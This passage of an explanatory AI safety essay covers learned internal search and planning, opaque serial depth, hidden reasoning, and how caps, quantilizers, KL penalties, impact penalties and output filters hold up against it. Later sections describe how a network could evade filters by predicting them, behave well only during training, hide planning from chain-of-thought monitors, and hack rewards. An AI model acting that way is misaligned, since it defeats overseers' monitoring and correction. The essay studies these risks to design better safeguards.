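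The network had learned a lot from its searches, but it was still 2,130 points weaker than the full program. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. We also can't tell from the ratings how the network picks its moves, since either stored judgement or an internal search could produce the same playing strength.

### Chess without explicit search

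Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to teach a network the skill of a chess engine. They used Stockfish 16, which searches through many possible continuations, to evaluate the legal moves in positions from 10 million human games. The dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion evaluations, or about 8,864 days of Stockfish's running time. They trained a transformer (the type of network used in language models) with 270 million parameters to predict these evaluations. They compared it with several chess engines, including the open-source Leela Chess Zero, which learned by playing itself, much as AlphaGo Zero did.

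| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, policy network | No | 2292 | 88.6% |
| 270M transformer | No | 2299 | 95.4% |
| Leela, value network | No | 2418 | 95.9% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per move | Yes | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2858 | 99.6% |

The policy network rates moves and the value network rates positions. Search added 440 points to the better of the two. The transformer also reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other bots. The rating against people isn't comparable with the tournament figures, so it doesn't mean the transformer was stronger than Leela with search.

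These 2024 results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how far a network can get without a tree search around it. The transformer couldn't have played this well by memorizing positions, because almost every game soon reaches positions that have never occurred before. The surrounding program helped a little by running the transformer on every legal move, usually around 30, and playing the one with the best score. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that the transformer learned an approximation of Stockfish's evaluation, but they didn't look inside it to see whether it considers future moves.

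### A definition of internalization

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give a formal definition of this kind of transfer. Let h_θ(x) be the output that a network with weights θ computes directly from input x. Let P(h_θ) be a slower procedure that calls the same network many times, for example to write a long chain of thought and then an answer. New weights θ′ internalize the procedure if

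$$h_{\theta'}(x)=P(h_\theta)(x)\quad\text{for every input }x$$

and the new network always takes less time than the procedure did.

The definition requires the two networks to belong to the same family, so it doesn't cover a transformer that learns from a chess engine. Tsilivis and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero as an example of the general idea, but its network can't meet the definition exactly, because a network that chose the same move as the search in every position would play just as well.

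Their main theorem shows that exact internalization is possible for a task called parity. The input is a string of d bits (zeros and ones), and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the bits in k hidden positions are ones. Learning this directly from examples is very hard with the usual training methods, but it becomes easy if the training data include the running answer after each hidden bit. If the hidden bits are 1, 0 and 1, the running answers are 1, 1 and 0.

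The network first learns to write out all the running answers. Training then removes them from the data one at a time, starting with the earliest, until only the final answer is left. Tsilivis and colleagues proved that, with about d³ examples per phase (times a logarithmic factor), a simplified one-layer transformer very probably learns to give the right answer in one step for every possible input.

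The finished network adds up the hidden bits all at once, gets 2 in the example, and outputs 0 because 2 is even, rather than running through the old steps more quickly. So a network can internalize a procedure and end up using a different method. Likewise, a network trained to reproduce the results of a tree search might contain nothing that resembles a tree search.

Experiments on related tasks were less successful. Transformers had to track a counter moving around a cycle, where each input set how far it moved, and report its position after 15 to 25 steps. After internalization, many networks were nearly perfect on ordinary inputs. But when the researchers skewed the inputs so that their total was unusually high or low, the internalized networks succeeded much less often than networks that still wrote out each step. In the runs the paper plots in detail, accuracy on skewed inputs fell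 as training removed more of the written steps.

Tsilivis and colleagues think the theorem avoids this problem because its simplified transformer has a built-in function for telling odd from even, whereas the networks in the experiments had to learn an equivalent. Counting around a cycle doesn't involve choosing between plans, so we can't be sure that internalized search would fail the same way. But the result is consistent with the example of the robot that gets stuck at a locked door.

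### Ways of looking for internal search

A network can play a game well without searching, so researchers look for evidence of search in its activations and weights. They can train a probe to predict something, such as a later move, from the activations. They can also change the activations and see whether the output changes, either by replacing some with those from a different input (activation patching) or by adding a chosen direction to them (steering). Other methods trace which internal features influence an output, or read the algorithm from the weights.

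| Method | What a positive result shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Information about a later output is present | Whether the network uses it |
| Patching or steering | Changing the activations changes the output | Whether the network compared alternatives |
| Tracing features | How internal features lead to a particular output | Whether the same explanation holds for other inputs |
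| Reading the weights | Rules that the network applies to any input | What the uninterpreted parts do |

### Sokoban agents that plan

The best evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. The agents studied in this game learned by trial and error, with no built-in planner or model of the game. Their network runs its computation three times before each move and carries its memory over to the next move.

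Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, which way the agent would next push a box off that square and from which direction the agent would next step onto it. The probes did far better with the network's activations as input than with only the board. Together, their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

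The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is less formal. In some levels, the decoded plan first followed an obvious but blocked route, then switched to a longer one that worked. The plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving.

To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They changed the activations to indicate the long route. The agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they changed, compared with 28% to 34% when they added random directions instead. It pushed the box the long way in 56% to 81% of levels, compared with 4% to 32% with random directions.

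Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the algorithm. The network has grids of numbers, called channels, with one number for each square of the board. A high number in one of the "down" channels means that a box on that square will later go down. The network starts short paths next to the boxes and the targets, and repeated patterns of weights extend them one square at a time from both ends. A path that runs into a wall picks up negative numbers, which spread back along the path and erase it. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both paths stayed active.

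They also erased the memory of different channels to see which mattered. Erasing the 59 channels that store paths lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%. When the researchers made the weights that extend paths 1.4 times as strong, an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solved a 40-by-40 level.

This is search in a fairly ordinary sense, because the network builds several paths, drops those that fail and chooses between the rest. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers exist. It is debatable whether the network has an explicit objective, as the definition requires, since the same numbers both store the plan and measure its quality. Those numbers also differ from the training reward, which subtracts 0.1 points for every step. The path channels don't record length, and the agent usually takes short paths only because they connect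 first. The difference is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that an internal search can select for something other than what the engineers rewarded.

The network is small, and its grid-like structure and repeated computation suit this kind of search unusually well. Researchers still can't interpret 21 of its 96 channels. But Taufeeque and colleagues found the same mechanisms in four other training runs, and Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simplified Pac-Man game.

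### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version of Leela's policy network that processes each of the 64 squares much as a language model processes a word. They selected 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one didn't, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

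In each puzzle, the network chooses a first move, the opponent replies, and the network moves again. Patching the square where the network's second move would land had an unusually large effect on its choice of first move. In one middle layer, the average effect was enough to lower the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. Among squares not directly involved in the puzzle's first moves or in the change to the board, the most influential would on average have lowered it only to about 37%. A probe could also predict the network's second move with 92% accuracy.

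The researchers found a connection that carries information from the later move's square back to the earlier move's. It is one of about 1.5 million numbers of its type, yet in more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting it to zero would lower a 50% chance of the correct move to 18% or less.

These experiments show that the network uses information about a future move, at least in difficult puzzles that it solves. The experiments follow only the best line of play, so they don't show that the network compares it with other lines. In 83% of the puzzles, the opponent replies on the square where the first move landed, usually by capturing a sacrificed piece, and the effects were weaker in the remaining puzzles. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, although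 this varies greatly between positions.

Even if a network looks ahead, what it finds may not determine its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on puzzles whose solutions the network had "forgotten", and concluded that learned habits can override look-ahead. So finding a search mechanism inside a network isn't enough to predict what it will do.

### Planning a rhyme

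A language model writes one token at a time, but some tasks require it to prepare for a word that comes later. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Anthropic researchers. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found features for "rabbit" already active at the end of the first line. When they suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had also shaped the words leading up to it.

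The study covered only a few examples from one model that outsiders can't inspect. In 2026, three groups looked for the same thing in open models, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

Maar and colleagues gave 23 models the first line of a rhyming couplet and, at the end of that line, steered them towards a different rhyme for the second. The models switched to the new rhyme, and the words before it changed too. To check whether these words prepared for the rhyme, the researchers removed the first line and the final word of the second, then let the models finish the second line again. The models chose a word with the intended rhyme more often than chance. The researchers conclude that implicit planning occurs in models with as few as a billion parameters, though it is weaker there.

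In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) traced features in Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes both the later word and a context that fits it. The largest model met this standard for short phrases. For example, after "Someone who handles financial records is", a feature for "accountant" led it to write "an" instead of "a". In couplets, changing the rhyme features often changed the final word in the larger models, but the new second line didn't make the new rhyme any more likely than the old line did. They conclude that even the large models in their study seldom plan far ahead.

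Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, focused on the line break between the two lines of a rhyming couplet. At that position, probes found information about the coming rhyme in the largest model of each of three families. But when the researchers patched the activations at the line break, only Gemma-3-27B reliably switched to the other rhyme, in up to 63% of its attempts. The other models took the rhyme directly from the last word of the first line.

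| Study | Models | Main test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | Steer the end of the first line | Rhyme and earlier words change |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Change rhyme features and test the new line | Rhyme often changes in larger models, but the line hardly prepares for it |
| Ma and Rui | Three families, up to 70 billion parameters | Patch the line break | Only Gemma-3-27B depends on it |

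Much of the conflict arises because the studies used different tests. Steering the last word of the first line resembles changing the prompt, because that word determines the rhyme. A model that used that word only when producing the rhyme would respond the same way without planning. Steering at the line break is a better test because the line break has no rhyme of its own, so a model that depends on it must have moved the rhyme information there before starting the second line. The studies agree on this test, since Maar and colleagues also found a strong effect only in Gemma-3-27B and a Gemma-2 model that Ma and Rui didn't test.

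The harder disagreement is over whether a model prepares for the rhyme while writing the second line. Maar and colleagues' method of having the model finish the line again provides real evidence that it does, though a line about darkness could also end in "night" because of its subject. Hanna and Ameisen may have missed some preparation because they kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while comparing the two lines, which could hide a small difference. It seems most likely that many models prepare a little for a coming word, while planning a whole line is rarer and depends on the model.

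Probes alone would have been misleading, because they detected the rhyme at the line break in models that didn't use it there. *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) relied on probes to argue that larger models within a family plan their answers more. Hanna and Ameisen object that a probe could also predict the future outputs of a model that just counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which requires no planning.

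None of the rhyme studies shows a model building several complete lines and choosing the best. Writing towards a single goal is planning, but it is a much weaker process than the Sokoban agent's search. There is some evidence that broad search improves slowly as language models get larger. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) separates the ability to reason about what actions do from the ability to explore many combinations of them. On the study's scale, reasoning about actions rose by 4.34 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size, while exploring combinations rose by only 0.07. The study measured performance on planning problems, so it doesn't show whether any search happened in the activations or in the text.

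How a model is trained may matter more than its size. During ordinary pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" is still given the correct "an" before it has to predict the next word, so failing to plan does little harm. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistakes. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this creates more pressure to plan. If so, models with long reinforcement learning runs could plan further ahead than the ones in these studies, and their opaque serial depth (how long they can compute without writing readable text) would limit how much of that planning stays hidden.

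## Which limits still hold when the search is internal

In the ten-thousand-plan example, the base distribution gave each plan, including the disastrous one, a probability of 0.01%. If the plans come from a trained network that already searches for something the disaster would provide, the network might give the disastrous plan a probability of 30%. Best-of-n and quantilizers bound how much more likely an output becomes than it was under the base distribution, so they give little protection when the base distribution is dangerous. The table assumes, as before, that the proxy ranks the disaster highest.

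| Selection rule | Chance of disaster if the base probability is 0.01% | If it is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| One draw, no selection | 0.01% | 30% |
| Best of 5 | 0.05% | 83% |
| Best of 100 | 1% | Practically 100% |
| Quantilizer with q = 50% | 0.02% | 60% |
| Quantilizer with q = 1% | 1% | 100% |

The bounds are still true but rule nothing out, since a hundred times 30% is 3,000% and no probability can exceed 100%. Nearly a third of the time, even a single draw returns the plan that the network searched for.

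Measures of optimization also become misleading. Always choosing the disaster is now only 1.2 nats from the base distribution, down from 9.2. On Yudkowsky's scale, it takes 1.7 bits, down from 13.3. The comparison leaves out the other 11.6 bits of search because they happened inside the network.

If each draw had a 30% chance of disaster, a tester who took 20 draws would miss it less than once in a thousand tries. But the probability can differ between situations. An agent that looks for red things behaves perfectly in mazes with red doors, so a tester who uses only those mazes will measure a base distribution that looks safe but doesn't apply elsewhere.

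This matters only if the network searches for the wrong thing, and there is still limited evidence that language models search broadly inside their activations. It would help to know how much hidden search a network could carry out, and its architecture sets some limits on the amount.

### Opaque serial depth

A transformer runs through a fixed stack of layers to produce each token. If a line of reasoning needs more consecutive steps than one run allows, the model has to write some intermediate result in tokens, where a person or a monitoring program can read it. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a way to measure this limit.

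They represent a network as a circuit of simple operations, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The depth of a circuit is the length of its longest path, and the depth of the function f that the network computes is

$$\mathrm{Depth}(f)=\min_{C}\;\max_{P\text{ in }C}\;\mathrm{Length}(P),$$

where C ranges over circuits of reasonable size that compute f, and P over the paths through each circuit. Opaque serial depth applies this to the stretches of computation between readable points, and takes the deepest one.

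Their small example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies the input by a weight (one step) and sets negative results to zero (one step). Each neuron in the second layer multiplies (one step), adds four numbers in pairs (two steps) and sets negative results to zero (one step). The output multiplies (one step) and adds (two steps). The depth is therefore at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. The number of neurons in a layer hardly affects the depth, because adding twice as many numbers takes only one more step.

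For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand, ranging from 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The length of the text makes little difference, as doubling it adds 20 steps for the largest model.

These figures are upper bounds, because a more efficient circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps and the network may use only a small part of its depth. A high figure therefore isn't evidence that the network carries out long hidden chains of reasoning, though a low one rules them out.

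A network of limited depth can still compare many plans if it is wide enough to hold them all at once. If it has already scored 10,000 plans in parallel, it can find the best one in 14 rounds of pairwise comparison, and a million plans would take 20 rounds. Thousands of steps therefore leave ample room for a broad search. Long searches, where each step depends on the last, are harder to fit in. Under widely believed conjectures, circuits whose depth grows only logarithmically with the size of the problem can't solve every planning problem in Markov decision processes. But that result concerns how difficulty grows with problem size, and doesn't show that a particular plan is too complicated for 10,000 steps.

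### Architectures with longer hidden paths

Transformers have short hidden paths compared with some alternatives. The table below follows Brown-Cohen and colleagues' analysis. L is the number of layers, D the width of the activations, T the number of tokens in the text and K the number of reasoning steps.

| Architecture | What can stay unreadable | Opaque depth grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One run through the layers | L × (log T + log D) |
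| Recurrent network | A hidden state carried from token to token | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent reasoning | All the reasoning, which the network passes on as activations instead of words | K × L × (log T + log D) |
| Memory stored as activations | Everything computed in earlier sessions | No limit from L, T or D |

If a model as deep as the largest Gemma 3 took 1,000 latent reasoning steps, its opaque depth could be nearly 12 million.

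All of this depends on what counts as readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, propose a rule that engineers can apply before they train a model. Roughly, an output counts as readable if the network first learned to produce human-understandable material there, its vocabulary hasn't since gained symbols or vectors without such a meaning, and nobody has modified the network to treat the text as a code for something else. For a standard transformer, the depth is then about

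$$L\,\big(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil+\lceil\log_2 S\rceil+17\big),$$

with L layers, width d and a text of S tokens. With 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and 131,072 tokens, that comes to 5,160. Doubling the width adds less than 5%, whereas doubling the number of layers doubles the depth. Sheffield and colleagues found no open model with a chain of thought that exceeds 17,000. (They count basic operations slightly differently from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so figures from the two papers aren't directly comparable.)

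A drawback of the rule is that more of a model's search can become hidden without changing its measured depth. If training teaches a model to do several written steps in one pass, its depth under this rule stays the same, although less of its reasoning appears in the text. The same is true if reinforcement learning makes the chain of thought unintelligible.

Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, show how much the choice of readable points can matter. DiffusionGemma starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and a set of vectors. If the states between revisions are unreadable, the opaque depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma 4 model. If they are readable, it is 23,571, or 1.1 times. (The model usually stops after 12 to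 16 revisions, so the first figure is normally about a third as large.)

The team tested whether the vectors carried anything beyond a few candidate words. They reduced each vector to its eight most probable tokens, or to the tokens with a probability above 3%, and the model did just as well on benchmarks. Most of the tokens above the 3% cut-off were close to words in the final text. These results are good evidence for the lower figure in DiffusionGemma, but Engels and colleagues warn that different training, such as a lot of reinforcement learning, could make the same kind of vector much harder to read.

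OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has made the subject more urgent. According to Fortune (2026), it uses recurrent depth, meaning that it runs some of its layers several times before producing a token. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is somewhat reassuring, because running 32 layers twice gives no more depth than running 64 layers once.

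The same post reports two objections. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, argues that OpenAI may have set the number of loops low for now and could easily raise it. An earlier looped model, Huginn, trained with 32 loops on average and could run with 64, although the largest looped model in published research uses only two. Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, asked experts on circuit complexity about limits on depth, and so far they agree that such a limit has to be very low to be of much use. Irving's objection would also apply to ordinary transformers, and it seems right given how many plans fit into a few thousand parallel steps.

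Redwood Research proposes that AI companies regularly report externally verified information about how much hidden reasoning their architectures allow, measured by opaque serial depth. Without such reports, outsiders can't calculate the opaque serial depth of a closed model.

### Reasoning without written text

Depth describes what a network could do, so researchers also test what models actually do when they have to answer immediately. Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025) tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mostly easy competition maths problems, with no written reasoning allowed. The model solved 45% of them, and 51% when the prompt also contained irrelevant filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300. Rows of dots, Latin placeholder text and repeats of the problem worked about as well.

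Filler tokens contain no information about the problem, but the network runs its layers at every token, so each extra token adds parallel computation that the final answer can draw on. This barely changes opaque depth, but it adds the width the model would need to compare more options side by side.

Greenblatt gives several reasons for caution. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, which filler seems to help most, and some may have appeared in the model's training data. Very long filler often made results worse.

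These figures are already out of date. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) reports that, without written reasoning, Astra solved 77% of what appears to be nearly the same set of problems, compared with 39% for GPT-5.5, and that filler added about 12 percentage points. The post also estimates a time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that the model gets right half the time. Astra's is probably between 15 and 40 minutes, compared with 3 minutes for GPT-5.5.

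The estimate is rough because Astra got almost everything right on ten of the 37 benchmarks. To compensate, the researchers added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail them all. This lowered the estimate for tasks with short answers from 2.5 hours to 19 minutes. Separate tests by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, also suggest that Astra can solve long problems without written steps. The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that Astra solved problems this way that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes, compared with at most 6 minutes for earlier models.

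A moderate increase in depth might explain much of this jump. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* cites a finding from open models that having 1.3 times as many layers doubles a model's time horizon. Sheffield and colleagues think Astra could be two or three times as deep as OpenAI's earlier models. By that rule, its horizon would be 6 to 18 times as long, or about 19 to 55 minutes if we start from GPT-5.5's 3 minutes. But the rule comes from a comparison with several confounding factors, and repeating layers probably helps less than adding new ones, so the match with the observed jump may be a coincidence.

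Network depth is not the only cause of hidden reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) found that models reason better without writing out their reasoning when their base model is better at predicting text. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects further evidence of this link. Developers have always tried to improve prediction, so hidden reasoning will probably increase even if nobody builds deeper networks.

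Solving a maths problem silently doesn't require comparing plans, so none of these results demonstrates internal search. Astra's hidden reasoning doesn't yet seem to be a general search procedure. Astra solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles (a similar game with arithmetic), which often require trying a number, finding a contradiction and going back. But it solved 78% of chess puzzles, up from 34% for GPT-5.5.

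### Candidate caps and quantilizers

When the network that proposes candidates searches internally, a cap on the number of candidates still bounds what the selection step adds. The designer now also has to assume that the network rarely proposes the disaster in its current situation. Without internal search, this is fairly natural to assume about complicated disasters, because a plan with many unusual steps is unlikely to come up by accident. With internal search, such a plan can be the first one the network proposes.

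Selecting among more candidates can make a dangerous network safer if the proxy ranks the disaster last instead of first, because the program then returns the disaster only when every candidate is the disaster. If each candidate has a 30% chance of being the disaster, that happens 9% of the time with two candidates and 0.2% with five. A cap of one candidate would then be the worst choice, since it leaves the risk at 30%. But a network that can predict the scores could favour harmful plans that score well, and the figures in the first table would then apply again.

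A quantilizer keeps its full guarantee if its base distribution is a fixed record of what people did and no network generates the options, because nothing a network has learned can change the record. However, this system can't propose anything new. A network trained to imitate the record could propose new plans, but it might also search internally. If a network carries out the chosen plan, it could also depart from that plan.

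### Caps on reasoning and actions

A cap on written reasoning still limits how many consecutive steps a model can take in total. A model with an opaque depth of 10,000 can take up to 10 million consecutive steps if it writes 1,000 tokens, and up to a million if it writes 100. But under either cap, it can take 10,000 steps before writing the first token. The cap therefore helps only against plans that need more than 10,000 consecutive steps, and a designer who relies on it has to assume that every serious harm requires such a plan.

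A model that anticipated the token cap could do the important part of its planning without writing it out, and use its tokens on something harmless. It could also continue planning over many actions, using its earlier outputs as notes. A tight cap might therefore reduce the evidence of planning more than the planning itself. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) already describes Astra as less monitorable than its predecessor and better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought.

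When the search is internal, limits on an agent's actions hold better than limits on its search. Capping both the number of steps and the spending per step still limits total spending, however cleverly the agent plans. But internal search may well make each step more effective, so experience with a less capable agent is a poor guide to how much harm the same number of steps can do.

### Early stopping and KL penalties

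Stopping training early limits how much the run changes the network, but it can't remove a search process the network had already learned. It also works only if some sign of trouble appears in time. Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule is based on how often the agent takes each action. An agent whose goal is to reach doors and one whose goal is to reach red things take the same actions while all the doors are red, so the rule would treat them alike.

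If a network can also model the training process, it may have a reason to behave well until training ends. It would then pass the checks used to decide when to stop training, throughout the run. The late version of o3 showed part of this pattern, since its honesty depended on what it believed the grader wanted, but that study didn't test whether the model was planning for the period after training.

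A KL penalty constrains the network's outputs but not its internal computation. If the starting model gives the disaster a probability of 0.01%, a network that always chooses it still incurs a penalty of 9.2 nats. But the penalty used in training is an average over training prompts only. A network that always chose the disaster on one prompt in 1,000 would add only 0.009 nats to that average, and if it did so only in situations that never occur in training, it would add nothing. Relying on the penalty therefore also means assuming that training covers the situations that matter, and a network that can recognize training could choose the disaster only outside it.

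### Impact penalties

An impact penalty that a program applies at run time doesn't depend on the base distribution. A high enough λ still rules out the disaster even if the network gives it a probability of 30%, as long as the program also has a harmless option. The designer can guarantee one by always including the option to do nothing.

With internal search, the designer must also assume that the searching network can't influence how impact is measured. Attainable utility preservation relies on estimates of what the agent could achieve, and if the same network supplies them, it could understate the impact of the plans it favours. Even an independent measure has gaps, and a network that models the measure could search for harmful plans it misses, such as having a helper robot act on the first robot's behalf. External search can find such plans too, but internal search could find them without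 producing a list of candidates that engineers could inspect.

The guarantee is weaker if engineers use the penalty only as part of the training reward, as in SafeLife. The network then learns whatever behaviour scored well under the penalty. It might avoid disturbing green cells because it has learned to leave things alone in general, or only because it has learned something about green cells. If the network searches for plans, its own objective may not contain the penalty.

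One proposal would deal with this by using an impact measure to restrict which optimizers training can find. Engineers would build an explicit optimizer into the core of the model and let training adjust only its objective, which would have to be simple enough for people to inspect and flexible enough to be useful. They could then add an impact penalty directly to that objective. The penalty would apply only during training and testing, when a model may be capable but hasn't yet learned what its developers want.

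Nobody has shown how to do this for a modern network, and there are two obvious difficulties. First, ordinary training doesn't produce a separate objective that engineers could edit. The Sokoban network, for example, uses the same numbers to store the plan and to measure its quality, so there is no obvious place to insert a penalty. Second, if the model contains other trainable layers, another search process could develop in them, outside the restricted optimizer.

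### Output filters

A filter checks whatever the network proposes, so it still works when the proposal comes from an internal search. If the network proposes the disaster 30% of the time and the filter misses 1% of disasters, one gets through in 0.3% of attempts. That is 3,000 times the risk with the original base distribution, but a hundredth of the risk without a filter.

This calculation assumes that the network's choice of plan is independent of the filter's mistakes. A network that could predict the filter would propose only plans it expected to pass, and if it could find even one gap, it would use that gap on its first attempt. A limit on retries wouldn't help, because plans the network rejects internally never reach the filter. There would be no blocks to count, and the record would contain only one approved action.

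So the designer has to assume that the network is bad at predicting what the filter will do. It should help to keep the filter's details secret and to give the filter information that the network lacks, such as records from other agents. Training the network against the filter's verdicts would make the assumption less safe, because the network would learn what the filter misses. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes from tests of new models that several properties that make monitoring work are weakening, which is a reason not to take this assumption for granted.

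Fixed permissions rely least on the network. An agent without permission to delete a database can't get it by predicting anyone's judgement, because the rule doesn't involve judgement. To get around the rule, the agent would need a flaw in the software that enforces it, or a permitted action with the same effect, such as overwriting every record with blanks.

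## Comparing and combining the two kinds of limit

A quantilizer can limit harm without a list of harms, as long as harm is rare in its base distribution. A filter or an impact penalty can work with any base distribution, but somebody has to define harm well enough to measure it. Because the two kinds of limit depend on different things, one can work where the other fails.

### What each kind of limit needs and costs

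| | Process limit | Outcome limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the designer must trust | The base distribution | The measure of harm |
| What it bounds | At best, how much more likely an output becomes | The harm that the measure detects |
| What it costs | Rare good plans | Useful plans with large or unfamiliar effects |
| What greater capability does | Can make the base distribution dangerous | Helps the system find gaps in the measure |

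*Embedded Agency* compares a base distribution to a large heap of apples, one of which is rotten. A random pick is probably fine, even if nobody has inspected the apples. An impact measure has to meet a harder standard. In *Safe impact measure*, Yudkowsky (2015) requires it to capture changes to everything a human might care about, with no loopholes that let a "low impact" action destroy a lot of value. It must also raise few enough false alarms that some strategies still count as low-impact. A filter for one narrow harm, such as deleting a database, can be much simpler.

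The guarantee from a process limit is always relative to the base distribution. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study models that learn from an automatic check, and they call a wrong answer that passes the check a hack. If the KL divergence from a reference model is K nats, then

$$|p_{\text{hack}}-p_{\text{hack, reference}}|\leq\sqrt{K/2}.$$

At 0.02 nats, the probability of a hack can change by at most 10 percentage points. At 2 nats or more, the formula allows any change in that probability. If the reference model already hacks 40% of the time, even a tight bound leaves hacking common.

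Moya and colleagues also show that such a penalty controls how far the model moves but not in which direction. Suppose the check accepts two answers, A and B, and only one of them is correct. The training record is the same whichever one is correct. An update that makes A less likely and B more likely reduces hacks if A is wrong and increases them if B is wrong. So no method that uses only this record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. They propose auditing some accepted answers, which adds information about which ones are wrong. Filters and impact measures also add such information, although it may be inaccurate, while a cap or a KL penalty does not.

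Process limits also reduce performance. In the 2026 paper *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, a stronger KL penalty restored answer quality but removed most of the improvement in instruction following. The paper's own training method kept more of that improvement at similar quality, so part of the loss came from the crudeness of the penalty. An outcome limit reduces performance least when it targets a specific harm, because it can then allow unusual but harmless plans.

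Greater capability may change what a quantilizer builds, though its factor of 1/q stays the same. *Embedded Agency* warns that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilize. How well quantilizing prevents it from building a maximizer depends on how rarely people build one. If 5% of programmers would train a model to maximize some score, a 10% quantilizer could do so up to half the time.

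### Constraints on behaviour and constraints on effort

A limit can look strict without restricting behaviour much. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing a language model: training its weights, selecting among its answers and rewriting its prompt. A KL penalty directly limits how much the model's behaviour changes, but a budget for prompt edits doesn't, because one new line can change nearly every answer while a long addition may change almost nothing. Caps on reasoning length also fail to limit behaviour change directly.

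Even a direct measure of behaviour doesn't rank systems by risk. In Wahi's example, three outputs are equally likely and all worthless, but the proxy gives the second a score of 1 and the others 0. One system can move 0.280 nats from the base distribution, but only towards the first output. Another can move only 0.013 nats, but towards the second. The proxy overrates the first system by at most 0.33 and the second by up to 0.40, so the system that stays closer to the base distribution can exploit the proxy more.

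Wahi argues that a hard constraint sometimes removes an exploit more directly than a penalty on change. An agent that can't open the file containing the test answers can't copy them, whatever it has learned. A KL penalty would only discourage copying, and it might barely do that if the starting model already copied answers.

Penalties can match hard constraints under one condition, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) states for an agent that can act alone or ask for oversight. Let c be the highest cost per step of asking and overseeing, γ the discount factor, and η the smallest chance of a violation under any unsafe policy. A penalty λ for violations makes every optimal policy safe if

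$$\lambda>\frac{c}{(1-\gamma)\,\eta}.$$

With c at 0.1 and γ at 0.99, the penalty λ must exceed 100 if every unsafe policy has at least a 10% chance of a violation. If some unsafe policy has only a 1 in 10,000 chance, λ must exceed 100,000. If the agent can make the chance arbitrarily small, the theorem doesn't give a sufficient finite penalty. A hard constraint avoids this problem because it excludes a forbidden action however rarely the agent would take it. But it only works for actions that someone can specify, and nobody can write a rule for every way of harming a company.

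### Which kind of limit to prefer

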